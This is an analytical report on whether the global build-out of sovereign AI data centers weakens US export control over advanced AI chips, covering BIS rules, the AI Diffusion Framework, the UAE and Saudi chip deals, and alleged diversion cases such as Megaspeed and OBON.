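# Does the worldwide spread of sovereign AI computing weaken control over advanced chips?

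## What the chip chokepoint controls and what makes computing sovereign

The most capable AI systems run on data-center processors that only a few companies can design or make. Since October 2022, the US government has used its authority over those companies to keep the fastest chips out of China. Over the same period, governments including those in Abu Dhabi, Brussels and New Delhi have set out to build large AI data centers at home, an effort known as sovereign AI, mostly with the same American chips. Whether the spread of these data centers weakens American control depends on what that control consists of and how much a government gains by having the machines in its own territory.

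### Three companies and a growing set of rules

An advanced AI chip is a data-center processor, such as Nvidia's H100 or newer GB300, fast enough to fall under US export controls. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of these chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power at over 60 percent. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei supplies a small but growing part. Nvidia owns no factories for these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines.

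Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms and countries control it that their governments can deny the product to others. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip shipped from a Taiwanese plant to a Malaysian buyer can therefore need an American license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first used this authority against AI chips on October 7, 2022. It required licenses to send China any chips at roughly the level of Nvidia's A100 or above, or the equipment to make them. A year later BIS (2023) changed the performance thresholds and extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Under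 the new rules, BIS would presume approval for most applications from outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in one of those countries. In 2024 BIS created a program for pre-approved data centers and put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

### Buying, siting and using

When people speak of the chokepoint, they can mean control over who buys chips, where the chips are kept, or who uses them. Export licenses control who can buy chips, and they apply at the time of export. Control over where chips are kept has to last for years afterward, because a buyer can resell them or ship them elsewhere. Moving chips to a buyer or country barred by the rules is called diversion. Controlling where chips are kept doesn't settle who uses them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND,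 pointed out on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the January 2025 chip rule, that users don't need to have an AI chip on site. A customer can connect from another country, which is known as remote access.

Suppose an American cloud company fills a data center in Malaysia with Nvidia chips and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. This is close to a real case. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance was a top cloud customer of both Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, about what Meta had worldwide in early 2024, and that some of it was probably for ByteDance.

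In this example the buyer is American, so the control on buying has worked as written. The chips are where the owner said they would be, so nobody has diverted them. Yet the company training models on them is Chinese, and if it had tried to buy the chips itself, it would not have had the presumption of approval because of its parentage. BIS acted against such arrangements only in November 2026, when it began to require licenses for data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

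The owner's nationality matters here too. The US government can order an American cloud company to drop a customer, and no one has to touch the hardware. If a Malaysian company owned the same building and chips, Washington would have to rely on conditions it had attached to the sale, on Malaysia's help, or on the threat to withhold the next shipment. A map of where chips are does not show these differences in control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that the location of a system in its data does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many systems are available over the cloud.

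### What a government gets when it buys sovereignty

Sovereign AI compute here means AI data centers that a government sponsors at home to gain control over its AI, often with foreign chips and partners. Governments differ widely in what they mean by control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) sorts their aims into four, using categories from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. A state may want to govern what crosses its borders, which in AI mostly means keeping data at home. It may want effective authority over infrastructure inside the country, and the economic growth that comes with it. It may want to keep outsiders from shaping its institutions or culture. South Korean efforts to build national language models, for example, gained force after GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan. Or it may want other states to recognize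 it as a serious technological power.

Companies sell to buyers with each of the four wishes. Yew and colleagues reproduce a map of Nvidia's involvement in sovereign AI around the world, taken from the company's 2024 investor presentation, and warn that vendors may define sovereignty on their own terms.

A more practical way to judge a project is to ask which country's territory and law it falls under, who operates it, and who supplies its chips. A Microsoft data center in Frankfurt is German only in location. US law can compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so both governments have a claim on what happens inside. JUPITER, the European supercomputer at Jülich, also has a German operator, but its roughly 24,000 main processors come from Nvidia. China comes closest to having all three at scale, but its supply of domestic chips is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics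 of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same split between ownership and territory across the whole industry. Swiss companies have links to nine of the 137 positions they identify in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies have links to one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. They caution that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

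A country with its own data center also needs a model to run on it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including allied governments. They conclude from the episode that most countries can realistically own the capacity to run models and govern their use, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

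The European and Indian programs fit that description fairly well. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 treats domestic data centers and clouds as essential to European sovereignty. It provides for a network of "AI factories" around public supercomputers and up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it aims to mobilize €20 billion for the gigafactories. Nvidia is the main chip supplier for the existing machines. Under India's public program, the IndiaAI Mission, the government subsidizes access to chips that private Indian companies own and operate. By late 2025 the program offered about 38,000 chips, mostly Nvidia's, with some from AMD, Intel and others.

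Private plans are much larger than either. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists three Indian announcements, of three, one and one gigawatts, and projects 21 gigawatts for Europe by 2031. According to the forecast, multi-gigawatt plans outside the US and Europe carry a higher risk of never being finished.

### Who operates the data centers outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt so far to measure the gap between where data centers are located and who controls them. The team searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find sources and checking each entry by hand, and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries. For each project they recorded up to 26 variables, including the host country, the operator and its nationality, and the announced investment. Chip counts are public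 for few projects, so the team used investment, which totaled $360 billion, as a rough proxy for computing power.

American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects described as AI-related, their share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Companies from the host country accounted for 11 percent of total value and 19 percent of AI value. American companies were involved as operator, funder, owner or hardware supplier in projects worth 93 percent of the AI total. Every AI project that disclosed its processors used American-designed ones.

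More than a third of the value had no identifiable operator. Leaving that part out raises the American share to about 75 percent, but nobody knows whether the unidentified operators resemble the known ones. The reported foreign-operated share, about 53 percent, counts Chinese companies' data centers inside China as foreign. Without those, it is closer to 49 percent. Data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

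Richardson and colleagues asked how much of the world's computing the United States could claim some jurisdiction over. They took an industry estimate that 54 percent of large data-center capacity is on American soil and added the American-operated share of the rest, which gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent. They concede that this may be too high, because Chinese facilities are hard to find and unlikely to have American operators. They also note that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country. Still, a government can spend billions on a national data center and leave it subject to American legal claims if a company such as Amazon or Microsoft operates it.

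### How dispersed AI computing is now

Despite the announcements of sovereign AI computing, the chips remain concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else. The American share is growing and reached 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's release.

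Other counts differ in detail. A slide in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States 75 percent, China 15 percent, the European Union under 5 percent and all others 5 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It is harder to tell who uses the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on.

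Dispersal is modest as a share of the world's computing and may be shrinking, but it still involves a large number of chips. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips, and finds that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year. Five percent of that total is about 850,000 H100-equivalents. For anyone worried about a single dangerous training run or a single large diversion, this absolute number matters more than the share.

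### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration tried to govern all of this with one rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS issued in January 2025, a week before the change of president. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could import chips freely. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Nearly all other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, fell into a middle tier with caps on chip imports.

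BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each middle-tier country received about 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, which Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, converts to 49,901 H100s. There were several ways to get chips into such a country:

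| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders, with notice to BIS but no license | 1,699 H100-equivalents |
| Ordinary licenses, counted against the country's cap | 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027 |
| National authorization for a vetted company, in one country | about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Universal authorization for a vetted company from the top tier | no more than 7 percent of the company's AI computing in any one such country |

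American companies with the universal authorization also had to keep at least half their AI computing in the United States and three-quarters in top-tier countries. In return for access, vetted companies accepted conditions that involved all three kinds of control. They had to account for their chips twice a year, admit inspectors, reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers, screen customers and notify the government when someone trained an advanced model. The rule also put export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the largest unpublished models, because someone who stole them would not need the chips to train the model.

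The reasoning was that demand had outgrown what the United States could host, so some clusters would be built abroad whatever Washington preferred. The rule would keep the largest clusters at home or with close allies, hold middle-tier countries about a generation behind the frontier, and offer chips in exchange for better security. On ChinaTalk, Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, added that BIS has little capacity for inspections and, without a baseline of where chips are, has difficulty knowing where to look.

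Industry disliked the rule. Nvidia said publicly that it would reach even gaming hardware, but Heim replied that for the middle tier it covered only data-center chips. Oracle and Microsoft argued that rationing would push customers toward Chinese suppliers, though Microsoft accepted the security standards and objected to the caps. Their argument was weak on timing, since even Harithas, who otherwise criticized the rule, judged that Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term. The companies' complaint about lost revenue was sounder, since Patel noted that chips barred from one country could not all be sold elsewhere while Western data centers were short of space. But Heim expected the rule to simplify licensing for the big cloud companies, because one authorization would replace a license for every shipment.

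The European Commission objected that the tiers split the European Union. Ten member states were in the top tier and seventeen were not, among them Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. The Commission said European purchases were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. According to Harithas, Washington left the seventeen out because it wanted partners whose export enforcement matched its standards. That test may be fair country by country, but it doesn't suit a single market in which goods cross from Germany to Poland without a customs check.

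For India and the other capped countries, the cap was as much a political problem as a practical one. The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 chips would have fitted under it, but a single gigawatt of private capacity, which can power roughly 700,000 H100s, would have exceeded it. The cap also fixed total performance while the frontier kept advancing, so a country that used its full allowance would have fallen further behind each year. Harithas predicted that capped countries would slowly build a middling technology base of their own rather than submit or turn to China. They would rely on open models, whose published weights the controls did not cover. Goodrich was less sympathetic, saying that some sovereign projects had real customers but others were questionable uses of $5 billion to $10 billion in public money.

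Nobody found out who was right, because the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with most of it. The compliance deadline was 120 days after publication. On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework and would rescind it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status. The text remained in the regulations until BIS removed most of it in November 2026. In the meantime, the older rules still applied, and the US government went back to bargaining with one government at a time, beginning that same week in May with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

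## The case for selling chips to the Gulf and other partners

After bargaining replaced the AI Diffusion Framework, the largest deals were in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both governments had spare money and energy but needed American licenses to buy the chips. Since then the Trump administration has moved from approving individual sales to waiving licenses for a list of Emirati and American buyers. How much control the United States gives up this way depends partly on how many chips are involved, which is hard to determine from the announcements.

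### Announcements, licenses and chips

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank (G42, 2025). That phase will cost $30 billion, and later phases will probably be spread over several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

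Little of this is running yet. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were still expected by the end of the year. The UAE's operating data centers, for AI and all other uses, total 476 megawatts, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026).

Saudi Arabia is building AI computing capacity through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with the company. Humain also plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, and Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would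 cost about $180 billion.

A recent Humain plan offers a way to estimate how many chips a site can power. In October 2026 the company announced about 27,000 Nvidia processors and up to 84 megawatts, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Stargate UAE's gigawatt could power about 320,000 chips, and the full campus about 1.6 million. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a figure of only around 100,000 for Stargate UAE. That would mean 10 kilowatts per chip, which seems too high unless much of the site starts out empty.

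The licenses have covered far fewer chips than planned. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the first approvals, in October, went only to American companies. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Humain's allotment is about 6 percent of the purchase it announced the same day.

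| | Announced | Authorized | Under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 5 GW campus, starting with 1 GW (about 320,000 chips) | 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; license-free from July 2026 to April 2027 | First 200 MW (about 64,000 chips) expected in 2026 |
| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips; more than 6 GW | 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | About 27,000 chips, in phases from late 2026 |

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* objected that G42 would receive vastly more computing power than the Diffusion Framework allowed. That is true of the plans but not of the November license. A GB300 does at least two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the 35,000 licensed chips equal roughly 88,000 H100s. This exceeds the Framework's ordinary cap for a whole country, but a vetted company could have imported the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Stargate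 UAE at full size would far exceed any of the Framework's limits for an Emirati company.

Figures for chips actually installed are scarce. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) gives one, though Aleria's expansion includes a data center in the United States.

### License-free access for the Emirates

In July 2026 BIS dropped the license requirement for chips going to approved recipients in the UAE. The list in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, as well as G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other companies in the UAE still need licenses, even if the state owns them. MGX, a state-backed investment firm that has put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, is not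 on the list, but BIS said it would "favorably review" applications involving the firm.

The rule does not limit the number of chips or require that they be inspected or monitored. Separate prohibitions on certain end uses and end users still apply, so G42 may not pass its chips to a barred Chinese company. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The Commerce Secretary decides on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

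Humain has no such exemption and still needs individual licenses, though most of Washington's other partners don't need licenses at all. The regulations contain a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS stated in the July rule that it was enforcing the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with parents in China or another arms-embargoed country. France and India are outside those groups, so a French or Indian data center can import Nvidia chips without the security terms that Washington negotiated with Abu Dhabi.

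### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that export limits cost American companies revenue they could have reinvested in jobs and innovation at home, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. The administration made a broader case in its AI Action Plan and in an executive order promoting exports of the "American AI technology stack", a package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that the administration hopes American technology, "like the US dollar, is adopted around the world". OpenAI's similar program, OpenAI for Countries, helps governments build data centers, and its first project abroad was Stargate UAE.

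Huang's point about revenue may well be right, but it has little to do with control, since Nvidia earns the same from a chip whoever ends up using it. The claim that exports strengthen American control rests on three premises:

1. A buyer who is refused American chips will buy Chinese ones.
2. A country that runs on American chips will depend on Washington afterward.
3. The terms of sale will keep Chinese companies out.

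### Would a refused buyer turn to Huawei?

The license requirements of late 2023 delayed or halted major projects in the Gulf. Chinese companies then offered Gulf governments AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*. The American Security Project concludes that the controls ceded influence over the region's AI sector to China.

But offers don't always lead to sales, and the best-known purchases don't fit the theory. The Middle East Institute points to Huawei's AI data center in Riyadh, which opened in September 2023, a month before the new controls. It also cites a report by Malaysia's national news agency that the country had become the first outside China to deploy servers with Huawei's Ascend chips at a national level. Malaysia was filling data centers with Nvidia chips at the time, so it hadn't been refused American chips. G42, which did have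 to wait for licenses, removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, partly in anticipation of its 2024 agreement with Microsoft.

Huawei's limited output also weakens the argument. Around the end of 2025, the Middle East Institute judged the Ascend 910C to be one generation, or two to three years, behind the best American chips. Scale was a bigger obstacle than quality, because China could not yet make and deploy advanced chips abroad at gigawatt scale. Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's chip output in 2026 supports this, and Chinese AI companies want those chips themselves. A Gulf government turned away by Nvidia could probably get a modest Huawei system, but it could not get one the size of Stargate UAE.

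The Institute, which favors the sales, argues from these facts that the United States has perhaps a few years to tie the Gulf to American systems before China can compete for such projects. This forecast is plausible, but it depends on Huawei catching up and on buyers staying with American suppliers when they replace their first chips.

The administration has since reopened sales to China as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the GB300 does not. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The exporter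 must also certify that the sales will not make American customers wait longer, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users. A Chinese company that wants the same H200 for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

The new policy partly fits the first premise. If refused customers turn to Huawei, selling H200s in China takes business from Huawei in its largest market. But every H200 that a Chinese company buys may also free an Ascend chip for export, perhaps to Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur, where the administration most wants to keep Huawei out. The policy also weakens the claim that Gulf sales are worth making because they keep American technology away from China, since Chinese companies can now apply for the H200 directly. The restrictions on Gulf buyers now mainly protect the GB300's lead over the H200, which is worth something but less than keeping advanced American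 chips out of China altogether.

### What leverage is left after delivery

Installed chips keep running even if the US government disapproves of their owner. American leverage over a Gulf data center therefore comes from the buyer's need for the next generation of chips, and from the American companies that operate the equipment or supply the models.

G42 shows how strong the first kind can be. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the company gave up Huawei equipment in 2024 and then built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centers. It has now held exploratory talks, first reported by Bloomberg, about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep its chip access past April 2027. Such a sale would extend American control well beyond what any export license provides. It would also put the UAE's national AI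 champion under foreign ownership, even though the program was meant to give the country control over its AI.

The pressure worked because each permission was partial or temporary. The approval for Emirati government agencies, by contrast, has no end date. BIS issued the July rule without public comment and could withdraw the approval just as quickly, but that would stop only future shipments. Withdrawal would also be politically difficult. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the UAE as increasingly important to Washington's strategy toward Iran, and BIS cited Emirati help in the war as a reason for the rule.

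The leverage that American operators provide varies by project. At Stargate UAE, G42 owns the site, while Chavez expects OpenAI and other American companies to run the models and cloud services. Amazon will operate the cloud in a separate zone it is building with Humain, a Saudi company. Humain is expected to own and operate everything at its own "AI factories", using Nvidia's chips and software. Withdrawing American staff and services would badly damage the first two projects but do much less harm to Humain's factories, at least until their chips became obsolete.

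The United States may also come to depend on the Gulf. BIS values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) warned that the United States had escaped its dependence on the region's oil and should not repeat it with AI. Nobody has measured how much such ties would restrain an administration that wanted to cut off chips, but they mean a cutoff would hurt some American companies with considerable influence in Washington.

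### Can the terms keep China out?

The strictest known terms come from the 2024 partnership in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Chavez describes a binding agreement between the companies, negotiated with input from both governments. G42 promised to screen customers and exclude Chinese entities, and a joint committee was to review compliance every quarter. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. However, the text is secret, and the agreement appears to cover only the parts of G42's data centers that Microsoft operates.

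The larger deals of 2025 had no equivalent when Chavez reviewed them that October. The UAE had agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for chips, and he expected licenses to ban Chinese technology and staff and to give American officials inspection rights. The November approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying his company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its own UAE licenses. These accounts suggest that the terms were serious, but the terms are not public, so outsiders cannot check them.

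The July 2026 rule weakens this part of the case because approved buyers no longer have to apply for the licenses to which conditions could be attached. G42's monitoring and its agreement with Microsoft may continue, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. But the obligations now depend more on private contracts and undisclosed agreements between the two governments. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States received in return.

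China hawks in Congress have not been satisfied either. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked in May 2025 for verifiable safeguards before any further agreements with the UAE. In November 2026 he called for chip controls in the annual defense policy bill.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objects to the July rule on different grounds. She called it corrupt because MGX had used a cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a Trump family company, for a $2 billion investment. She also said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, the World Liberty stake was a half-billion-dollar investment made four days before the inauguration, and at least 10 later policy actions benefited the UAE.

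ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced it. Even if they did, that would not prove that any chips will reach China. The allegation matters for control because the arrangement relies heavily on official discretion. If G42 breaks its promises, the same administration must decide whether to renew its approval, and a president whose family has business with G42's owners has a reason to be lenient.

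Most outside assessments fall between these critics and the administration. The Middle East Institute wants more trade, with a formal compact and faster approvals. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf monarchies could use the technology for surveillance, repression or military purposes, a danger that excluding Chinese customers does not reduce. The Center on Global Energy Policy calls the administration's approach a high-risk gamble and does not claim to know whether it or the earlier restrictions will prove right.

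Chavez gives the fullest conditional defense of the deals. He thinks they could tie the Gulf to American technology and serve as models elsewhere, as long as Washington formalizes oversight and replaces one-off deals with a common framework. Otherwise, he warns, the projects could be "technically American, but strategically unaligned". Nine months after his brief appeared, BIS gave G42 license-free access under a rule that contains no such oversight terms.

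## Whether chips placed abroad end up serving Chinese companies

Critics of the chip exports worry most that Chinese companies will end up using the chips. That can happen through diversion or remote access. Most of the public evidence comes from Southeast Asia and concerns commercial companies more than government programs.

### What the rules allowed

Until November 2026, American rules treated diversion and remote access very differently. Sending advanced chips to China without a license has been illegal since October 2022, but renting them abroad was "generally allowed under US law", according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI company, is among the companies known to rent chips this way. A Chinese company can also have a foreign subsidiary buy chips for its own data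 center abroad, but this has required a license since November 2023.

| | From October 2022 | From November 2023 | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending chips to China | License required | License required | License required |
| Selling chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Generally allowed | License required | License required |
| Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | License required above a threshold |

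BIS may not accept the bottom row as it stands. In its November 2026 rule, it made claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Still, a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba used in 2025 was probably there lawfully, whereas moving a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a license was illegal.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It grew out of a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Since 2023 it has reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 processors (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026).

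US officials noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold. This comparison is a reasonable test because running so many chips takes a lot of power. All 136,000 processors would need about 200 megawatts if they were H100s, or about 420 megawatts at the power per chip planned for Humain's Saudi site. But such a gap does not prove diversion, because a company can keep chips in a warehouse while it waits for data-center space.

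Nvidia's explanations have not settled the matter. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Nvidia's statements to Bloomberg and Bloomberg's findings. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything in place. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through server makers by 50,000, more than a third of Megaspeed's reported total.

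When the sales stopped is also unclear. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments say that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the following month. Nvidia also dates its ban to June 2025. But that November it told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it had to stop selling to Megaspeed and had been told it did not.

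Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in the same month. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban, but that quantity seems large for parts and replacements. Megaspeed imported half as many GB300s as the department licensed for G42 that November, after months of negotiation between governments. Exports to Malaysia did not generally need a license at the time.

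Trade records can show that chips arrived in Malaysia, but not that they stayed there. Malaysia is now investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent its imports on to other countries, and Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, which the government confirmed on November 16, 2026, without announcing charges. Megaspeed's ownership could matter as much as the location of its chips. If investigators decide that its ultimate parent is Chinese, it needed licenses to buy the chips, even if they are all still in Malaysia.

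### OBON and the Super Micro servers

The case of OBON, a company in Bangkok, is more closely connected to sovereign AI. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

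One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The other two pleaded not guilty. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish who received the servers.

Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the unnamed company was OBON and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

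OBON created Siam AI, which became Thailand's sovereign cloud champion and its first official Nvidia cloud partner. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant ran both companies for a time. Siam AI says that it had no part in the alleged smuggling and that it imports chips for its own use, but a person familiar with its operations told Bloomberg that OBON was one of its suppliers. In 2024 OBON had announced only a small data center in Bangkok, so its later spending of $2.5 billion on servers should have prompted the same questions about capacity as Megaspeed did.

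According to the indictment, Super Micro audited the customer and paused shipments in October 2024, then briefly paused them again in April 2025. OBON's imports rose steeply in April and May 2025, just before the AI Diffusion Framework was due to require licenses for Thailand. The increase overlapped with the weeks when prosecutors say the $510 million in servers went to China. Lawful buyers also had reason to hurry, but the timing suggests that people in the trade expected the license requirement to work. In August 2025, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to the company, and the hold was still in place in March 2026.

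### How much reaches China, and through whom

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

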